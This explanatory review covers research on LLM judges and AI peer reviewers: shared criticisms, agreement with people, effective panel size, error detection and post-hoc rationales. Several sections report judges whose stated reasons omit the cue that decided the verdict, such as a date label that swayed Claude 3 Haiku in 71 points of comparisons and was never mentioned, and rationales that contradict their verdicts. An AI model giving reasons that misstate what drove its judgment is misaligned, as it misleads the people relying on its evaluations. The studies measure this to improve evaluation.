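Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed the shortage of human explanations. They had 12,000 comparisons with human comments and 48,000 with only a verdict. They trained a second model on the comments to write a list of key points for any comparison, then used its lists to check the judge's explanations. For each key point, the judge could be right, silent or wrong:

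score for reasons = 2 × right / (2 × right + silent + 2 × wrong)

A judge that covers two of four key points correctly and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it instead omits one of those two and gets the other wrong, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Wang and colleagues' measure treats missing and contradicted reasons the same way.

The two methods also differ in how they reward a correct verdict when the judge's reasons don't match the list. Wang and colleagues give it no reward, the same as a wrong verdict. Li and colleagues give full credit for the verdict and add a bonus for good reasons. An incomplete list therefore does less harm under Li and colleagues' rule, because a judge with a valid reason that nobody wrote down still gets some reward.

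On seven benchmarks, Li and colleagues' judges did better than judges trained with Wang and colleagues' method. Some of this advantage may come from more training data, since Wang and colleagues' method needs human comments and so could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons. But Li and colleagues' judges also beat judges trained with another reason-based method that used all 60,000.

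## Do AI judges that agree with one another share reasons?

AI reviewers of the same paper repeat one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers do. The clearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms by human and AI reviewers. About 21% of all pairs of criticisms matched when the reviewers were two models, compared with about 3% when they were two humans.

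The paper gives both 3.1% and 3.4% for people. The lower figure leaves out pairs that also cite the same evidence. The AI figure of 20.9% includes such pairs, so the right comparison is with 3.4%.

### Overlap between AI reviewers

Each AI reviewer could open the paper's files, run its code and search the web. All three got the same prompt, which asked for at most five criticisms. Human reviewers had no such limit, and this exaggerates the gap between 21% and 3%. With complete agreement, the pair rate is 25% for two lists of four points and 12.5% for two lists of eight. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, so 21% is close to their maximum if each point had only one match. Human reviewers asked for their five most important criticisms might also overlap more, because they would leave out small complaints that nobody else made.

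It is easier to interpret a count of the points that only one reviewer made. On the 53 papers with three AI reviews and three human reviews, the AI reviewers together made 12.7 points per paper, including 3.1 that only one of them made. The human reviewers made about 26, including 11.5 that only one of them made. So at least two reviewers made about 76% of the AI points and 55% of the human ones. False matches probably inflate the human figure. According to Kim and colleagues' corrected figures, one human reviewer covers 25.8% of another's points, so two could cover at most 52%.

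Points from different models also matched more often than points within a single AI review. Between models, 20.9% of pairs of points made the same criticism, compared with 13.5% within a review. Human reviewers showed the opposite pattern, with 3.4% between reviewers and 6.0% within a review. Models with room for five criticisms apparently spread them over the paper but choose many of the same ones as each other.

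Some of this similarity may come from the setup. Editors at *Nature* choose reviewers who can assess different aspects of a paper, while the three models received the same instructions and files. If one model had checked only the statistics, another the code and a third the earlier literature, they would probably have overlapped less.

AI reviewers' points overlap much less with those of human reviewers than with one another's. The table shows what share of a human reviewer's points other reviewers also covered.

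| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

Compared with a second person, a single AI reviewer commented on many more of the parts that the first person had criticized, but it made hardly any more of the same criticisms. When an AI reviewer and a person criticized the same part, they made the same criticism 42% of the time (27.1 / 64.2), compared with 59% for two people.

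Criticisms that AI reviewers share can still be good. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. They also judged whether each criticism was significant and well supported. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. But when three AI reviewers formed a panel, only 1.8 criticisms per paper met all three standards and came from only one member. The figure was 3.9 both for panels of three people and for panels of two people and one AI reviewer.

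Kim and colleagues do not report how often the criticisms that several AI reviewers shared were wrong, but the scientists' comments suggest one way a shared criticism could be. Their most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that an AI review showed no knowledge of what was normal in the field. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an ecology paper because its statistical models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist replied that 36% is impressive in ecology. If three models applied the same general standard, an editor would see three reviewers agree on a fault that specialists would not consider a fault.

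### Similar text and similar scores

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used a cruder measure and also found that AI reviews resemble one another. They converted each review into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and content, then measured how close the lists were. For 60 papers from ICLR 2026, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviewers and 0.81 for human reviewers.

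Much of the resemblance had little to do with the paper under review. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.65 when GPT-5.1 wrote them, 0.55 when a Claude model did and 0.47 when people did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in under 1%. The gap between AI and human reviews grew when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries do not explain it. Still, two reviewers can ask how a method handles something and mean different things. In Gusev's data, shared criticisms rose sharply while the similarity of whole reviews hardly changed, which is another reason not to treat this measure as a count of shared reasons.

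The difference was much smaller among reviews submitted to ICLR, where shared criticisms have become more common. A detector labeled 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-written. Their similarity across papers was 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Conference reviewers use different models and write their own prompts, which may make their AI-written reviews more varied than those in an experiment. The comparison group also included reviews that people had written with some AI help.

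In the experiment, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers evidently responded to something that mattered less to people, possibly the writing. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite each paper after seeing an AI review of it, and the AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the researchers describe the changes as stylistic.

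### Judges asked about one quality at a time

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of LLM judges that reached the same verdict with pairs that did not. They asked 21 models to choose the better response in 50,013 pairs, with both responses in a pair answering the same request. Each model then compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy, one at a time. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the responses, because some judges favor whichever comes first.

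Judges that chose the same winner agreed only slightly more often about the responses' attributes than judges that chose different winners. They agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 85.9%. If two judges gave a clear answer about all 87 attributes, they would disagree on about 7 if they chose the same winner and about 12 if they chose different ones.

Both figures somewhat overstate how often the judges agree. They leave out two models that strongly favored a position, and they count a comparison only if both judges gave the same answer in both orders, which excludes many close calls. With all 21 judges, agreement between judges who picked different winners falls to 83.6%. Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. Judges who picked different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness, but only 64.2% about factual accuracy and 66.0%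 about whether the final answer was correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The judges gave these answers when prompted, rather than volunteering them as reasons. A judge asked which response is more specific has to pick one, even if specificity had no effect on its verdict and would not have appeared in its explanation. Human reviewers also answered questions on Elsevier's form about topics that their ordinary reviews left out. Seven people who answered questions like those in *JudgeProfile* agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of overall choices. They saw only 23 cases, most chosen because models disagreed about them, but the result suggests that high agreement on prompted questions is not unique to AI.

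What differed between judges was how much each attribute counted. Cao and colleagues estimated this with a model that predicts a judge's verdict from its attribute comparisons:

probability of choosing response A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The constant b is any general leaning toward A, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A judge's weights were stable when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99), but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61. For instance, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights show which attributes correlate with a judge's choices, but not how the model computes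 those choices.

In one case, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found plan A more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 over which plan was better. Two judges can also agree on a winner for different reasons, if one mainly rewards detail and the other mainly rewards another quality of the same response.

### When judges write their own rubrics

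In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that LLM judges often agree because they all reward polish. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores on single answers by the same model correlated at 0.72. Averaging explains most of this gap, which Song and colleagues call a paradox. A model's rank depends on its average score over 100 tasks, and averaging 100 scores shrinks random differences between judges by a factor of ten. The models were also easy to tell apart, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale.

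To find out why the judges agreed, Song and colleagues changed the procedure for answers by two of the best models. Each judge first recalled knowledge of the subject and listed its possible biases, then wrote its own rubric and scored the answer with it. The researchers reasoned that agreement based on knowledge of the subject should survive this change. Agreement fell, which they take as evidence that the original consensus was shallow.

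A simpler explanation is that each judge used its own checklist in the new procedure, whereas all three used the same checklist for each task in the original. Two judges that score different things will agree less, however deep or shallow their first opinions were. Further tests by Song and colleagues help separate the two explanations. The table shows the correlations between judges' scores.

| What the judges used | Answers by DeepSeek-R1 | Answers by Qwen3-235B |
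|---|---|---|
| The same ready-made checklist | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Their own knowledge and their own rubrics | 0.22 to 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Their own criteria under five common headings | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| One rubric that Claude wrote after recalling its knowledge | 0.61 | 0.65 |

(The second row has ranges because the paper's two analyses give different figures.)

In the last row, judges that shared Claude's rubric, which drew on knowledge of the subject, agreed almost as much as they had with the ready-made checklist. Most of the fall in agreement therefore seems to come from giving each judge a different rubric rather than from using subject knowledge, although the last row covers only Gemini and GPT. Even sharing five headings, such as content and style, restored most or all of the agreement.

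Song and colleagues reply that shared headings push the judges back toward the same surface features. That could be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because they then treat low agreement as a sign of depth and high agreement as a sign of shallowness. They had no human ratings to show which scores were more accurate. They also report that agreement rose in education and academic writing and fell slightly in literature, and argue that noise alone would have lowered it in every field. But they place finance and politics between those extremes, which is hard to reconcile with the large overall fall.

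Individual cases support their view better than the correlations do. One answer was a pitch to investors for a company offering after-school tutoring in China, where a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren. Using the ready-made checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. Both gave the same poor reason for a high score, its professional presentation, and none of the three judges noticed the ban. After the judges recalled what they knew, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the ban and inconsistent financial figures, and GPT gave the pitch 3.7 for similar reasons, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

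In another case, the judges converged on a good reason. A report about a games company included overseas sales figures that its source did not contain. All three judges, using their own rubrics, identified the invented figures as the main problem and gave scores between 4.5 and 4.7. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate agreement and disagreement, so they do not show how often either happens.

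### Agreement with people

AI judges can agree because they all recognize quality or because they all make the same mistake, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how much AI judges agree with one another with how much they agree with people. Five models from different developers and three people scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two evaluators' scores.

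| Criterion | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up content | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Whether the answer meets the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The gap was smaller on the third, which involves checkable requirements. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that where judgment is subjective, the judges share a standard that people do not. Because they have only scores, they cannot tell whether the judges miss what matters to people or notice it and give it little weight.

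Adding judges helped up to a point. A large panel was roughly as good as one extra person, but not a substitute for several. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a panel's average score with the average of two people's scores, then compared a third person's scores with that same average. They report the results as angles, whose cosines are roughly the correlations. For acceptable language, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the two people's average, the average of all five judges reached 0.38, and the third person reached 0.43. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. For made-up content the limit was 0.43, close to the third person's 0.44, and for the task's requirements two judges were enough to beat the third person.

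At ICLR, human scores also predicted decisions better than AI scores did. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written reviews. The average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This comparison favors people, because most papers had more human reviews to average than AI-written ones. Area chairs also read the reviews before deciding, so the decisions are not an independent test of quality.

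### How many votes is a panel worth?

The limit on large panels follows from a standard formula. Suppose each vote has variance v and any two votes correlate at r. The average of n votes then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent votes has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be just as steady as the panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

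All n votes count in full if r is 0, but the panel counts as only one vote if r is 1, because every vote then repeats the first.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, applied this formula to language models' guesses about the results of web page tests. In these tests, companies show two versions of a page to real visitors to see which leads more of them to sign up or buy. Dooskin showed the models screenshots of both versions and asked which had won. Each panel consisted of 16 votes by one model, with the order of the screenshots varied. The votes correlated at 0.34 to 0.51, depending on the model and prompt. At 0.34, the panel was equivalent to 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.34) = 2.6 independent votes, and at 0.51, to just under 1.9. More votes would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r, which is 2.9 at a correlation of 0.34 and 2.0 at 0.51.

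A panel with a low effective number can still be right. Sixteen perfect judges would always cast the same correct vote, so their votes would correlate at 1 and count as one. Finding out whether votes correlate because of shared errors requires comparing them with the truth. Here, two Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, and two prompts for the same model agreed at 0.88, but each agreed with the actual winners at only about 0.2.

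Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions, although these results do little to promote its product. The recorded winners were also imperfect, because in 44% of cases the difference between the two pages was small enough to be due to chance. When Dooskin kept only the clear results, the main judge's kappa with the winners was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

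### Wrong together

AI reviewers given the same instructions mostly raise the same criticisms of a paper, whereas two human reviewers mostly raise different ones. There is less evidence that the AI reviewers' shared reasons are wrong. Studies by Baumann, Mukherjee, Dooskin and their colleagues found that models agree with one another more than with people or outcomes, but they compared scores or verdicts, and judges can reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons. The tutoring pitch is a clear example of judges overlooking the same fact, but it is only one case.

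In Dooskin's test on 109 new cases, all 16 of the model's votes agreed in 33. Six of its wrong unanimous calls involved just four kinds of design change. In one of them, every vote went to an interactive sign-up process that eased visitors in gradually, but the plain form had won. Dooskin suggests that the model had absorbed designers' beliefs about what should work. If so, the votes shared a wrong reason, although Dooskin inferred this from the pages the model chose and not from its explanations.

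Fifteen practitioners in that profession, with at least two years' experience, made the same kind of mistake when they judged 50 pairs of pages. They picked the winner 48.5% of the time. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.53, which made their 15 opinions equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

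## How can different reasons produce the same score?

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons without either making a mistake. The paper may have more faults than anyone could list, or the reviewers may care about different qualities. They may have had only a few grades to choose from, or have formed an impression first and looked for reasons later. Researchers could test each of these explanations.

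| Explanation | Why the scores match | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Each reviewer reports a few of the paper's many faults. | Pairs with equal scores share no more points than other pairs, and reviewers accept each other's points when they see them. |
| Weighing | The reviewers see the same strengths and faults, count them differently, and the differences cancel. | Reviewers agree more closely about each criterion than about the overall score. |
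| Coarse scales | There are few grades, and most papers get one of two or three. | Scores for different papers match almost as often as scores for the same paper. |
| Reasons found afterwards | An impression or a surface cue sets the score, and the reviewer then looks for reasons. | Changing the cue changes the score, but the reasons do not mention it. |

Several of these can be true of the same pair of reviewers.

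### Many faults, few of them reported

A simple model illustrates how sampling alone can produce similar scores for different reasons. Suppose papers have between 10 and 70 noticeable faults, with every number equally likely. Two reviewers each notice any given fault with a probability of 0.15, independently of each other, and take off one mark for each fault they notice.

The second reviewer notices 15% of all the faults, and therefore about 15% of those the first reviewer reported. In an average paper with 40 faults, each reviewer finds 6, and they have 0.9 faults in common (40 × 0.15 × 0.15).

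Their scores agree much better than that. A reviewer's count varies from paper to paper for two reasons. Some papers have more faults, which affects both reviewers, and each reviewer also has good or bad luck in noticing them. With p for the probability of noticing a fault and M for the number of faults in a paper (mean 40, variance 310):

variation the two counts share = p² × variance of M = 0.0225 × 310 = 7.0

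variation from luck = p(1 − p) × mean of M = 0.1275 × 40 = 5.1

correlation between the counts = 7.0 / (7.0 + 5.1) = 0.58

Two reviewers can largely agree about which papers are worse even when 85% of the points each raises don't appear in the other's review. Each reviewer might find about ten faults in a paper that has 70, and one or two in a paper that has 10.

In this model, the overlap depends only on p, while the correlation also depends on how much the number of faults varies between papers. If every paper had 40 faults, the reviewers would still share 15% of their points, but their counts would not correlate. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of how well scores agree, and vice versa.

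The model also predicts that reviewers who give equal scores share about 15% of their points, the same as reviewers who give different scores. Nobody has yet checked this with real reviews, although Gusev's data would allow it.

Real scores agree less than the model's, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 across journals. This is probably in part because real scores follow the number of weaknesses less closely. One fatal flaw outweighs ten unclear sentences, and Pier and colleagues found that the same number of weaknesses can lead grant reviewers to different scores.

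### Estimating the faults nobody raised

If sampling is the right explanation, the overlap between two reviews also gives an estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose each reviewer reports 6 faults and they share 0.9 on average. The second reviewer has found 0.9 / 6 = 15% of the first one's faults. If that reviewer also found 15% of all the faults, the total is 6 / 0.15, or:

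estimated total = 6 × 6 / 0.9 = 40

Together the reviewers have reported 6 + 6 − 0.9 = 11.1 different faults, so about 29 remain that neither mentioned.

This works only if all faults are equally easy to see. Suppose 10 of the 40 are easy to spot, with a 45% chance of being noticed, and the other 30 have a 5% chance. Each reviewer still finds 6 on average, but they now share 2.1, mostly the easy ones, and the estimate falls to 36 / 2.1 = 17, less than half the true number.

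Reviewers with different specialties cause the opposite error. Suppose 20 of the faults are statistical and 20 theoretical, and a statistician and a theorist each notice 25% of the faults in their own area and 5% in the other. They will again find 6 each on average, but only 0.5 of those will be shared, which gives an estimate of 72 faults rather than 40. Journal editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, so estimates from journal reviews could easily be too high.

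The estimate can change a lot from year to year, as Gusev's averages for ICLR show. In 2026, reviewers raised 7.2 points each and shared 0.61, which implies 85 possible criticisms per paper. In 2027, they raised 7.3 and shared 1.10, which implies 48. Reviewers or the language models they used probably began to concentrate on the same criticisms, since papers are unlikely to have lost almost half their faults in a year.

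Third reviews also indicate that some faults are much easier to see than others. If all faults had been equally visible in 2027, about 0.16 criticisms per paper would have appeared in all three reviews. Gusev's averages imply that about 0.4 did, although rounding makes this figure rough.

Many of the criticisms in a review are about things the authors could have done, such as another experiment, and there is almost no limit to those. An estimate of 85 possible criticisms therefore does not mean 85 mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors such as wrong formulas and mislabeled tables in 2,500 published AI papers, and found 4.66 per paper on average.

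### What planted errors show

Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by putting known errors into a paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on scholarly publishing, describes a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in which between 418 and 522 reviewers read each of three papers containing nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, they reported 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, or about 30%. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some reviewers found none.

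Reviewers are no better at finding naturally occurring errors than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

The *BMJ* trial also shows two problems with the simple model. More than 60% of reviewers reported one error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is twice the average rate. If reviewers work independently, at least 36% of pairs would both report it. Reviewers also differed in thoroughness. The standard deviation of their error counts for the first paper was 1.9, but chance would have produced at most 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally likely to catch any given error.

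A reviewer who reports three errors may have seen more. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, recalled sending 300 reviewers a paper with eight planted errors and finding that nobody spotted more than five. One of those reviewers replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that their review had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. The model's 0.15 is therefore best read as the chance that a reviewer reports a fault, which may be well below the chance of seeing it.

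AI reviewers can find a much larger share of errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several on 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with a structured procedure caught 61% of the astrophysics errors and 81% of the machine learning errors, while two open-weight models tuned to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% of either. The *BMJ* study used different errors, so these figures can't be compared directly with its results for human reviewers. If two reviewers each independently catch 70% of a paper's faults, about 70% of the faults one finds will also be found by the other, which may help explain why AI reviewers repeat one another so often.

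*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial review tools on 10 psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so different systems found different faults. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. An estimate based on the overlap between reviewers' lists would not count faults like these, because faults that no reviewer can detect never appear on any list.

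### The same qualities with different weights

To score a paper, a reviewer has to convert different kinds of qualities, such as soundness and novelty, into amounts on a single scale of merit. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this step commensuration in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015). She is mainly concerned that reviewers systematically put some criteria ahead of others, which affects what gets published and funded. But reviewers can also differ from one another in how much weight they give each criterion.

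Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 6 out of 10 for clarity, 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty. Reviewer A cares most about clarity and weights it at 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others. Reviewer B weights clarity at 0.2 and the others at 0.4 each. Both weighted averages are 6, so the reviewers give the same overall score for different reasons.

A's score = 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.0

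B's score = 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.0

A might write that the paper is readable but could be better organized, while B might write that the idea is very original but the proof is weak. Neither would dispute the other's comment.

But this kind of match is a coincidence. If the next paper gets 8 for clarity and 4 for both soundness and novelty, A's score is 6.4 and B's is 4.8. Over many papers, different weights make scores agree less often, so they can't explain why equal scores would be common. The exception is when papers that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others, because then the weights hardly affect the scores.

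Data from *PRIMEAPE*, the multilingual test of AI judges, suggest that the weights given to different criteria often don't affect which response wins. People compared pairs of chatbot responses for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. A person preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in only 225 of 2,205 comparisons. In the remaining 90%, changing the weights could not have reversed the winner. Research papers have more qualities to trade off, as do responses compared on 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile*.

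Weighing can be the main explanation only if reviewers agree about the separate criteria, and human reviewers mostly don't. At *SciPost Physics*, they agreed barely more about rigor, significance or originality than reviewers at other journals agree about overall scores. Much of the disagreement therefore starts before reviewers combine the criteria into one score. LLM judges fit the explanation better, because those in *JudgeProfile* agreed on most attributes and differed mainly in how much weight they gave each one.

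A single LLM judge may weigh criteria differently from one comparison to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare every pair among six answers to the same question, in both orders. When the answers were of similar quality, the most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of pairs when the order was reversed. In a further experiment, such contradictions fell by 16% when a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for all 15 pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that, without a fixed rubric, judges shift their criteria to suit the answers they are comparing. The rubric may also have helped by making the judge reason more before answering, because another model became more consistent when it reasoned for longer.

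### Few grades, and one very common one

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score by chance, especially if the scale has few grades. Suppose a conference uses four grades, and reviewers give the middle two 40% of the time each and the outer two 10% each. Two reviewers who assigned grades at these rates without reading anything would match with a probability of 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.34, which is as often as pairs of reviewers matched at ICLR. On a 100-point scale, the same two reviewers might have given 58 and 64, so they would not be an example of equal scores with different reasons.

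Chance agreement is even higher when one verdict is much more common than the others. In *PRIMEAPE*, people called 94.6% of the comparisons on safety a tie, usually because neither response was harmful. Two people answering at that rate without reading the responses would agree about 90% of the time. Across all the criteria, a program that always gave the most common answer would have matched people's choices 66% of the time, more often than 11 of the 12 AI judges did.

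A yes-or-no verdict also hides how many reasons a reviewer had. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw will recommend rejection whether or not there are five more. *Peer Review and Rationalization* points out that a paper comparing Confucius with Aristotle might deserve rejection for a very poor grasp of either one. If the paper gets both wrong, a specialist in Chinese philosophy and a specialist in Greek philosophy can each reject it for a sufficient reason that the other never mentions.

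Chance-corrected measures such as kappa adjust overall agreement for matches expected by chance, but they can't show whether a particular pair of reviewers matched by chance. An editor who knows that kappa is 0.17 across journals still can't tell whether two reviewers recommended rejection because the paper was poor or because they recommend rejecting most papers.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

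Unlike in the explanations above, an evaluator's stated reasons may not have helped produce the score. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgments, and report a plausible cause instead. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

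Reviewers may do something similar. *Peer Review and Rationalization* compares peer review with grading essays alongside teaching assistants. The graders rank the essays in much the same order but describe the faults very differently, and some of their descriptions are incompatible. Sampling could explain why graders name different faults in a bad essay. It explains incompatible faults less well, because an essay can't have both, so at least one grader must have misidentified the fault. But this is one teacher's recollection, with no count of how often the descriptions conflicted.

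Some reviewers know their real reason and leave it out. A reader who replied to the post described focusing on concrete faults, such as a mistranslation or a missing reference, so that the author would learn something. Often this reviewer actually thought the paper needed so much work that the author would never produce anything publishable. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, did not know why they had made their choices.

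### Adding a label and watching the verdict

The stockings experiment is easy to run on language models, because a researcher can show a model the same text twice and change one detail. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues did this with six models in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). Each model judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, giving a choice and a brief reason. The researchers added a made-up label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels within each pair.

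The table shows the results for stories. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge picked the first story when it had the favored label and the second story had the other label.

| Judge | Shift toward "2025" | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift toward "educated" author | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
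| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A shift of 71 points means that the date decided at least 71% of Claude 3 Haiku's comparisons. Accurate reasons would have mentioned the date at least that often, but the model's reasons never did. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test using the same measures, also found that the justifications never mentioned the labels.

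Mentioning a factor in a reason is not good evidence that it influenced the choice either. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, but swapping that label hardly changed their choices. Preferring the newer text can be sensible for factual answers, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but that preference is harder to defend for a story.

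The study's design made after-the-fact reasons almost inevitable, because Marioriyad and colleagues told the judges to give their choice before their reason. A language model writes one word at a time, so a reason written after the choice cannot have influenced it. The results also may not hold for current models, since the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, changing something that ought to matter. They kept a conversation and a rubric fixed, and replaced a response that met the rubric with one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, though a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the responses, and some may not have met or violated the rubric as intended. Bagaria and colleagues also found, as Han and Kim (2026) report in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, that a program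 could often predict a judge's verdict from the wording of the rubric item alone. Two judges whose verdicts follow the wording in this way could give an answer the same score even if the answer had little effect on either verdict. Song and colleagues similarly suspect that judges agree because they all reward polish.

Length is another cue that judges may share. In *PRIMEAPE*, AI judges and people were about equally likely to favor the longer of two responses when the lengths were similar. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the AI judges chose it as better overall 9 percentage points more often than people did. Longer responses also contain more, so this difference does not prove that the AI judges rewarded length itself.

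In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded one of two summaries with redundant text and measured the effect on five small models' verdicts and explanations. The verdicts moved toward the padded summary by only 4 to 11 percentage points, but 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. A cue can evidently change the stated reasons more than the verdict.

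### Does the rationale support the verdict?

A rationale can fail to support its verdict, or it can support a wrong verdict well. The program that checked the rationales in *PRIMEAPE* seems to have understated how often they supported wrong verdicts. People read a sample of rationales for wrong verdicts without seeing the responses being judged. They inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right verdict from only 2%. The program inferred the judge's verdict from 70%.

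Han and Kim found a case of the first problem when they gave judges the same rules for counseling conversations in different wordings. One rule, in Korean, required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing." Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counselor had summarized, but then marked the rule as violated. It gave the right verdict when the rule was worded more plainly. Six inexpensive models changed their verdicts in 11% to 15% of cases when only the wording changed. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, did so in at most 3.5% of a comparable set of cases.

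Planted errors can show whether a judge that gives the right verdict also gives the right reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, with a deliberate error in one answer of each pair, and checked the rationales given with correct verdicts. On a set of difficult pairs, the share of these rationales that identified the error or another relevant difference ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%. The model that graded the rationales was also too strict, rejecting about 13% of those a human checker accepted. Still, it appears that some judges often choose the sound answer without naming what is wrong with the other.

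### Writing the reasons first

If reasons given after the verdict are suspect, developers could ask for them first. This seems to increase agreement between judges. When Han and Kim had judges write a rationale before the verdict, kappa between models from different companies rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rubrics and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones.

Asking AI judges for rationales first does not reliably bring their verdicts closer to human preferences. In *PRIMEAPE*, doing so slightly improved the match when a judge assessed all the criteria at once, but slightly worsened it when the judge assessed them one at a time. Most of the improvement came from three weak models that had often failed to give a usable verdict, and six of the other nine models did worse.

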